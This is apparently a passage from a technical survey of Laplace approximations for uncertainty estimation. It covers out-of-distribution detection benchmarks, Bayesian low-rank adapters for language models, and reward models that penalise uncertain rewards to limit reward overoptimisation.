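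where $C$ is a set of context points, inputs at which the method compares the network with the prior. After training, they linearise the network and apply the Laplace approximation with this prior. A user can then state that the function is smooth or periodic, or that it varies over a certain distance.

The linearised network can only express combinations of the functions in its Jacobian, so the posterior loses any variation that the prior allows in other directions. The choice of context points also matters. D'Angelo and Henning had noted of earlier function-space priors that controlling uncertainty on OOD inputs requires points that cover those inputs, and that choosing such points resembles training on OOD data. Cinquin and colleagues report better results on tasks where prior knowledge is available, but they claim only competitive performance on OOD detection, so a more meaningful prior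 gave no clear advantage there. The method also needs its own training objective, so it cannot be added to an existing network.

### When the training set grows

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty differs from being OOD, even with a perfect posterior. As the amount of in-distribution data goes to infinity, the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty disappears, yet OOD inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, fitted a linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied a last-layer Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the MAP weights alone.

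D'Angelo and Henning had already given a partial answer in 2021. A network can take any image as input, but the training distribution covers only some images, so disagreement about the rest may remain even with infinite data. In the two-pixel example, more training images of the familiar kind barely reduced the logit variance of the unfamiliar image. Images with the second pixel lit would reduce it further, but the training distribution contains none. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that such uncertainty should be called epistemic, since it cannot be reduced within the task.

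The objection is stronger against last-layer Laplace. With fixed features, a large training set usually varies along every feature direction, so it constrains nearly all the last-layer weights, and their variance shrinks roughly as $1/N$. How this affects detection depends on the score. Li and colleagues plotted the top softmax probability averaged over the posterior, which approaches the ordinary softmax probability as the posterior narrows. If the score is the variance itself, shrinking it by the same factor for every input doesn't change the ranking.

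If the objection is right, Bayesian scores should help most when training data is scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores outperformed their deterministic counterparts, which fits this prediction.

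### Removing the curvature

If the Laplace approximation detects OOD inputs because its posterior is wide in the right directions, replacing it with a posterior that is equally wide in all directions should make detection worse. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2025) tests this. Its method, ICLA, is a last-layer Laplace approximation whose precision matrix is $\delta I$ instead of $H+\delta I$. Removing the curvature term $H$ makes the posterior the same as the prior, except that it is centered at the trained weights.

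They trained ResNet-18 networks with three random seeds on each of three datasets and used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark with near and far OOD sets. The AUROCs were:

| Last-layer posterior | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGN | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
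| KFAC | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.817 | 0.889 |
| ICLA | 0.900 | 0.925 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.819 | 0.895 |
| ICLA, curvature never computed | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.807 | 0.898 |

Zhdanov and colleagues write that ICLA did better than the versions with curvature in five of the six comparisons, but one of the five is a tie with the empirical Fisher, and another is a lead of 0.02 percentage points. ICLA's clearest gains were on CIFAR-10, where it beat the GGN by about 1 percentage point.

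ICLA's tuning complicates the interpretation. The algorithm computes the curvature, chooses the prior precision that maximises the evidence with that curvature included, and then sets the curvature to zero. The Fisher therefore still affects the overall width of the posterior, but not its shape. The tuned prior precisions were 2.76 for CIFAR-10 and 3.06 for CIFAR-100.

The variant in the last row ignores the curvature by setting $H=0$. The approximate log evidence then depends on the prior precision $\delta$ only through the term $-\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2$, which keeps rising as $\delta$ falls towards zero. No positive $\delta$ maximizes it, so the result depends on where the search starts and when it stops. This variant still beat ordinary ICLA in four of the six columns.

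The prior precision matters about as much as the choice of curvature. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 7 lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.903 to 0.888, a larger difference than the one between ICLA and the GGN. A fairer test would try the same range of prior precisions with and without curvature. Without such a test, one cannot tell whether ICLA's advantage comes from the shape of its posterior or from its greater width.

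Zhdanov and colleagues attribute the result to the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher, a few of which are extremely large while nearly all the others are small. They argue that this pattern fits poorly with how the features of different classes vary. In their experiments, ICLA's advantage was larger when the classes were well separated in feature space. They then trained a network on five dissimilar classes from CIFAR-100 and replaced these one by one with kinds of tree. As the classes became more alike, the version with curvature overtook ICLA, so curvature can help when classes are similar.

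They also tried training methods that lead to flatter minima. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises weights whose loss rises steeply nearby, raised the near and far AUROCs of the version with curvature to 0.919 and 0.939. This left ICLA ahead by 0.4 points on near data and 0.1 on far data. A penalty on the size of the training gradient left ICLA ahead by about 0.6 points on both. That is smaller than its original lead over the GGN but larger than its lead over the empirical Fisher, so the penalty result only weakly supports the explanation. They report no plain softmax results for the retrained networks, so it is unclear whether these networks simply became easier to use for detection.

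Another explanation follows from the probit formula. Without curvature, every logit has the same variance, $\lVert h\rVert^2/\delta$, so the formula divides all the logits of an image by

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi\lVert h\rVert^2}{8\delta}}$$

For long features, this is nearly proportional to the feature length, so ICLA does almost the same as FOLD's feature normalisation. In FOLD's earlier example, a familiar image has features of length 10 and a logit gap of 5, and an OOD image has features of length 30 and a gap of 6. Plain softmax gives them confidences of 99.3 and 99.8 percent. With a prior precision of 2.76, ICLA gives 78 and 63 percent, correctly ranking the familiar image higher. The correction uses nothing about the training data except the trained network and one number. Part of ICLA's success may therefore come from normalising the features rather than from uncertainty about the weights.

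Li and colleagues found something similar with Mahalanobis distance, a non-Bayesian method that weights feature directions by the inverse covariance of the training features. When they moved this covariance gradually towards the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily, although the Gaussian model fitted the ID data less well. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset also improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. The useful directions therefore depend on the OOD data, and a covariance computed from ID data does not contain that information.

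The directional information in the last-layer Fisher added little or nothing on these benchmarks. This may not hold for a posterior over all the weights, where far more directions remain undetermined.

### Feature length and confidence

A posterior of the right shape is useful only if the score depends on it. The Fisher trace, for example, is computed from the gradients without the posterior. Igoe, Chung and colleagues argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) that such scores measure little more than the size of the final features and the confidence of the prediction.

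Their main target is GradNorm, introduced by Huang, Geng and Li (2021) in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm takes the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's prediction, differentiates it with respect to the last layer's weights, and adds up the absolute values. Low values indicate OOD inputs. Huang and colleagues contrast it with an earlier detector that uses gradients only to alter the input, and write that GradNorm's information comes solely from the gradients. But for $C$ classes the score equals

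$$\lVert h\rVert_1\,\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left|\frac1C-p_k\right|$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. Both factors are available from an ordinary forward pass, so computing the score does not require a gradient.

Igoe and colleagues then compared gradient scores with the part that depends only on the class probabilities. They used downloaded networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each dataset in turn as ID and the other two as OOD. The average AUROCs over the six combinations were:

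| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GradNorm, all weights | 0.892 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 |
| Fisher trace, last layer | 0.919 |
| Fisher trace, all weights | 0.921 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.932 |
| $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ | 0.933 |
| $\sum_k\lvert 1/C-p_k\rvert$ | 0.935 |

The differences between the best methods are small compared with the variation between datasets, so the result suggests that gradients added nothing rather than that they did harm. Using all the weights improved detection with the Fisher trace by only 0.002. The factorisation into features and probabilities is exact only for the last layer, but this comparison gives no sign that the other layers contributed much.

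On ImageNet, by contrast, feature size was useful. The average AUROC was 0.792 for top softmax probability, 0.864 for GradNorm, and 0.879 for feature size multiplied by the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$. Igoe and colleagues also tested a score that is nearly the last-layer Fisher trace but uses absolute values instead of squares. It reached only 0.694, although its uncertainty factor alone reached 0.799. One likely reason is that small feature size offsets high uncertainty when the two are multiplied, as in the Fisher trace. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying feature size by the corresponding measure of confidence also lowered the AUROC, to 0.748, even though both factors tend to be smaller for out-of-distribution inputs. Igoe and colleagues do not explain this drop.

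None of their scores uses a posterior covariance, so the experiments do not test SCOD or the Laplace variance, which also depend on how well the data determined each weight. But the experiments do give Laplace scores a baseline to beat, a simple combination of feature size and confidence. ICLA's results suggest that last-layer curvature often does not help them beat it.

*Laplacian Segmentation Networks* (Zepf, Wanna and colleagues, 2023) applied a Laplace approximation to image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. It found that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were correlated, and that mutual information, the entropy difference that is supposed to isolate the epistemic part, was not the best score for detecting out-of-distribution images. A formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty in theory may therefore not give the best detector.

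### Comparisons with other detectors

Daxberger and colleagues tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation lowered average confidence on OOD images compared with the plain network, but its AUROC was about the same. Deep ensembles had a higher AUROC but required training several networks. Confidence can fall while AUROC stays about the same, because shrinking the logits of all images by similar factors lowers confidence on all of them without changing their ranking much. Lower confidence on OOD data is therefore weak evidence of better detection unless confidence on in-distribution data stays high.

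More recent comparisons use OpenOOD. Zhdanov and colleagues set ICLA beside several simple detectors, and Park and colleagues used the same benchmark for FOLD in 2026. The two papers can be compared directly by averaging over OpenOOD's individual OOD datasets, two near and four far for each CIFAR set and two near and three far for ImageNet-200. Averaged this way, the results for top softmax probability and for ReAct agree to three decimals in both papers:

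| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.861 |
| Last-layer Laplace, GGN | 0.907 | 0.805 | 0.864 |
| ICLA | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.864 |
| ICLA, curvature never computed | 0.923 | 0.821 | 0.862 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 |

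The Laplace versions share networks and a tuning method, so their scores can be compared directly, apart from the questions about prior precision. Zhdanov and colleagues do not say whether they ran the simple detectors on the same networks. They probably did for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because KFAC's scores there are within 0.03 percentage points of plain softmax's on both near and far data. This close agreement also suggests that the KFAC posterior was so narrow that averaging over it changed almost nothing, as Li and colleagues would predict for a large training set.

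On ImageNet-200, every Laplace version did worse than plain softmax. If the networks were the same, the Laplace approximation made detection worse; otherwise, the gap of about 1 point may come from training, and the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. FOLD also had a tuning advantage, because its exponent came from a manual search, while the prior precision for the Laplace versions was set without OOD data.

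With the GGN, last-layer Laplace improved on softmax by 1 to 2 points on the two CIFAR datasets, in line with the 1 to 5 points that Pearce and colleagues found typical of uncertainty methods. Nearest neighbours, which uses no posterior over weights, did better than the GGN version on all three datasets. On CIFAR, only the Laplace version that did not compute the curvature matched nearest neighbours. These are all classification benchmarks, whereas SCOD had its largest gains in regression.

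## Laplace methods for language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. A user can then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. The Laplace approximation needs the curvature summed over the training data, but developers usually don't release the pretraining text, and the calculation would involve billions of weights. Laplace methods for language models therefore treat the pretrained weights as known. They compute a posterior over only weights that fine-tuning changes, using curvature from the fine-tuning data alone.

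When the Laplace posterior covers only the fine-tuned weights, an answer has high epistemic uncertainty if it would change under other values of those weights that fit the fine-tuning data about as well. The pretrained weights stay fixed, so the posterior includes no alternative values of them that would correct, for example, a chemistry error learned in pretraining.

There are also positive reasons to concentrate on fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) points out that large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuned ones are often overconfident. Fine-tuning datasets are also small, and epistemic uncertainty matters most when data is limited.

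### Laplace-LoRA

Their method, Laplace-LoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. LoRA keeps each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. For input activations $a$, the layer computes

$$h=W_0a+BAa$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536 weights, split between a matrix $A$ with 8 rows and a matrix $B$ with 8 columns. Yang and colleagues trained about 6 million adapter weights in LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

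Laplace-LoRA starts after ordinary fine-tuning and leaves the trained adapter unchanged. It treats $A$ and $B$ as separate linear layers and approximates the Fisher information of each with KFAC. For $A$, KFAC needs an 8-by-8 matrix for the gradients and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix for the inputs. The second matrix has as many entries as $W_0$, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory saving. Laplace-LoRA instead builds up a low-rank approximation of it without forming the full matrix. This step widens the posterior, as do the low-rank approximations described earlier.

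Treating $A$ and $B$ separately can widen the error bars further, because only the product $BA$ affects the output. In the earlier model with output $w_1w_2x$, both weights equal to 1, and 100 observations at $x=1$, the output variance at that input is 0.010 with the full matrix and 0.020 if one ignores the correlation between the two weights.

Yang and colleagues set the prior precision by maximising the evidence. For a multiple-choice question, they use only the next-token logits for the letters A to D. The linearised predictive gives a Gaussian over these four logits. They draw samples from it, apply the softmax to each and average the probabilities. The probit formula and the Laplace bridge did considerably worse than this sampling, possibly because they leave out the covariance between logits.

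Computing the Jacobian makes prediction slow because it takes one backward pass for each answer option, and each pass needs the stored activations of the forward pass. This is manageable for four options, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need 32,000 backward passes for every token generated.

### Calibration and distribution shift

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B with six sets of commonsense and reading questions and reported large improvements in calibration on in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the rival method ScalaBL, later reported less consistent results for Laplace-LoRA on a newer model.

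ScalaBL fits its posterior during fine-tuning by variational inference, which doesn't use curvature. An earlier variational method, *BLoB* (2024), learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$. ScalaBL instead places a vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices, so that the layer's weights are $W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and learns a Gaussian over $s$ alone. At rank 8, it learns eight variances per adapted layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, BLoB added about 1.6 million parameters to plain LoRA, while ScalaBL added 912.

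The table gives the ECE for that model, averaged over eight training runs. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Method | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, medium | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.201 | 0.161 | 0.042 | 0.101 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
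| Three LoRA adapters | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.038 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.133 | 0.048 | 0.338 | 0.379 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| BLoB | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| ScalaBL | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Laplace-LoRA was the best calibrated method on OpenBookQA and BoolQ and by far the worst on the two ARC datasets. On ARC-Challenge, where its ECE was 0.379, it was underconfident. It answered 85 percent of the questions correctly, and overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate of 0.15, so at least 0.23 of the ECE must come from underconfidence.

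To test distribution shift, Samplawski and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on undergraduate chemistry and physics questions. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE, at 0.143 for chemistry and 0.119 for physics. Plain LoRA had 0.233 and 0.232, and the two variational methods had between 0.162 and 0.169. However, each subject had only 100 questions, spread over many confidence groups, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.1. Laplace-LoRA was also less accurate than plain LoRA on chemistry, at 49 percent compared with 53 percent.

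Memory was a clearer limitation for Laplace-LoRA. On a model with 32 billion weights, it needed more than the 80 GB available, even with compressed weights and when processing one question at a time. BLoB and ScalaBL both ran on this model, although plain LoRA was already well calibrated on several of the datasets at that size.

### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Much of the same group later built a broader benchmark, described by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. It covers models of several sizes, some of which also accept images. The group's own ScalaBL is among the methods it compares. The ECEs on ARC-Challenge, for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, were:

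| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.183 | 0.319 | 0.429 | 0.457 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.039 |

Calibration improved with model size under plain LoRA but worsened under Laplace-LoRA. With Laplace-LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, so its ECE of 0.457 again comes mostly from underconfidence.

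Saturated predictions may be a cause, because they contribute almost no curvature. A larger model answers more of the training questions with near certainty, so fine-tuning may leave its posterior nearly as wide as the prior. Samplawski and colleagues also kept each method's original settings, so choosing the prior precision differently might reduce the problem.

Laplace-LoRA did better on Winogrande, where the pretrained model performs near chance and fine-tuning helps a lot. With the 8-billion-weight model and 640 training questions, it lowered the ECE from 0.227 to 0.189, though BLoB reached 0.108. With 10,234 questions, Laplace-LoRA and ScalaBL had the lowest ECE, 0.023, compared with 0.053 for plain LoRA.

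Samplawski and colleagues argue that the older tests mostly measure the wrong thing. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 percent, so the adapter had little new to learn. In that case, a Bayesian adapter is an elaborate way to correct confidence, and temperature scaling, which fits a single number, does this about as well. Unlike Laplace-LoRA, however, temperature scaling needs labelled validation data. For Winogrande, the benchmark gave it 30,164 validation questions, 47 times the size of the small training set.

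They also added noise to radiology images and measured each model's uncertainty when it answered questions about them wrongly. Plain LoRA stayed confident, while Laplace-LoRA, the variational methods and temperature scaling were all much less certain. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to clean and noisy images, so high uncertainty on the noisy images is weak evidence that a method has detected that they are unfamiliar.

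Bayesian adapters had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model starts with 10 labelled examples and repeatedly chooses 10 more. The Bayesian methods chose the examples on which predictions from different weight samples disagreed most, and all except Laplace-LoRA reached a better test likelihood than the plain adapters. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA was the exception because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. The likelihood also rewards good calibration directly, so the results do not prove that the successful methods chose more useful examples.

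Even a method applied after training may not need curvature. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter, with one overall noise level. In the benchmark, a search finds the largest noise level that barely changes the training loss. On ARC-Challenge with the 8-billion-weight model, this gave an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.429 for Laplace-LoRA. On the smaller Winogrande sets, Laplace-LoRA was slightly better. The results are mixed, like those for ICLA, the last-layer method in the previous section, which did as well without curvature as with it on most image benchmarks.

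Results elsewhere are mixed for Laplace-LoRA. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) presents another adapter trained end to end and reports that it had a lower negative log-likelihood than Laplace-LoRA in six of seven comparisons. Laplace-LoRA beat BLoB in four of the seven. But Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Laplace-LoRA is inconsistent across datasets and needs too much memory, and their tables support both points.

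### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to these experts instead of to added adapters. The method computes a separate KFAC block for the second linear layer of each expert, using only the tokens that the router sent there. Both KFAC factors are large for these layers, so the method stores low-rank versions of them. For a new input, it sums the output variances from the experts that the input activates.

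An expert that received few tokens during fine-tuning keeps nearly its full prior variance, so a prompt that activates it gets high uncertainty, which could in principle help detect unfamiliar inputs. But pretraining may have determined that expert's weights well. Because the curvature comes only from the fine-tuning data, the posterior variance is high both for an expert the model never learned to use and for one that fine-tuning didn't happen to need.

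Dialameh and colleagues report that their method was better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA on both models they tested. On the small Winogrande set with Qwen1.5-MoE, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.312 for the plain model, 0.052 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.031 for their method. With DeepSeek-MoE, the figures were 0.326, 0.043 and 0.025. When they left out one quarter of the layers at a time, omitting the earliest quarter hurt calibration most.

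These numbers may be unreliable. On small Winogrande, the accuracy of all six methods is exactly 3.0 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-MoE than for Qwen1.5-MoE, and on medium Winogrande the difference is exactly 1.0 point for all six. The accuracy error bars on both datasets are also identical for the two models. Separate training runs on different models would not normally produce such a pattern, so the results need independent replication.

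### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$s\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the logistic function. A developer can then sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward, which is known as best-of-$n$ sampling. As $n$ grows, the search increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates. This is called reward overoptimisation.

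Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used Laplace-LoRA to reduce the problem. It gives each reward a variance $\Lambda(x,y)$, and they subtracted a penalty from the trained model's reward:

$$r(x,y)-k\sqrt{\Lambda(x,y)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y)-k\,\Lambda(x,y)$$

Suppose one response has a reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The plain reward model ranks the second higher. With $k=1$, the first penalty lowers the rewards to 2.5 and 2, so the first response ranks higher.

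Yang and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges to label pairs of responses, then trained a reward model with 70 million weights on those labelled pairs. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a language model with 1.4 billion weights. As the small reward model was used to choose among more responses, its score for the chosen response kept rising, but the large reward model's score eventually fell. Either penalty considerably improved the large model's score, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty. An ensemble of small reward models also did much better than a single one.

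The variance penalty may have an advantage over a standard deviation penalty because preferences depend only on differences between rewards. The training data contains no information about a constant added to every reward, so uncertainty about that constant remains in $\Lambda$, though it can't affect which response is better. Suppose two responses have reward variances of 1 and 4, and an independent shared constant adds 21 to both variances. The gap between their standard deviations falls from 1 to 0.31, while the gap between their variances stays at 3. Using the variance of the difference between two rewards would avoid the problem.

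Yang and colleagues also combined the penalty with an ensemble, using the variance of the ensemble's average reward. They treat the members as independent and leave out the disagreement between their mean rewards. If two members have mean rewards of 3 and −3, each with a variance of 1, their formula gives a variance of 0.5, whereas the mixture of Laplace approximations described earlier would give 10.

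The experiment covers a fairly mild form of unfamiliarity, because the small reward model was trained on responses from the same language model that later produced the 12,500 candidates. Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further from the one that produced those responses. In one example, a model trained this way without a penalty produced a text that kept repeating "ensure" and "quality", which the small reward model scored at 7.1 and the large one at −0.9. Yang and colleagues evaluated the penalty only with best-of-$n$ sampling.

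*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites these Bayesian reward models as motivation. It uses variational inference rather than a Laplace approximation to infer a distribution over rewards from a few examples in the prompt, so its results are not another test of the Laplace penalty.

### From tokens to whole answers

The adapter comparisons above all used questions with a fixed list of answers, where the next token is the whole answer, so uncertainty about the token is also uncertainty about the answer. Samplawski and colleagues describe the focus on such questions as a limitation of ScalaBL, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA, and call for work on open-ended text. A Gaussian over next-token logits leaves out several things that matter for open-ended text.

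Uncertainty about a token can differ from uncertainty about the answer, partly because the same answer can have many wordings. A model might divide its probability equally among "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The first token is then very uncertain, even though all three wordings give the same answer. A token can also be nearly certain when the answer is wrong. Once a model has written the first half of a wrong name, it may give the second half a probability close to 1, because each token's probability is conditional on the preceding text.

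Uncertainty about the weights also makes the probabilities of an answer's tokens correlated. Suppose two settings of the adapter are equally plausible. The first gives each of two tokens a probability of 90 percent, and the second gives each 10 percent. Averaging over the settings separately for each token gives 50 percent per token, or 25 percent for the pair. But a single setting must produce both tokens, so the correct probability for the pair is the average of 81 and 1 percent, which is 41 percent. A method therefore needs the covariance between logits at different positions as well as at the same position.

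One could instead draw several adapters from the posterior, generate a complete answer with each, and check whether the answers have the same meaning. This would account for both the wording and the links between tokens, but it would require using sampled weights in the original network, which ruined predictions in the image experiments described earlier unless the posterior was narrow. Agreement would still not establish that an answer is true. Maximizing the likelihood fits a model to its training text, so more text that repeats a misconception makes the model more certain of it. The sampled adapters also share the same pretrained weights, so their answers can all contain an error that the model learned before fine-tuning.
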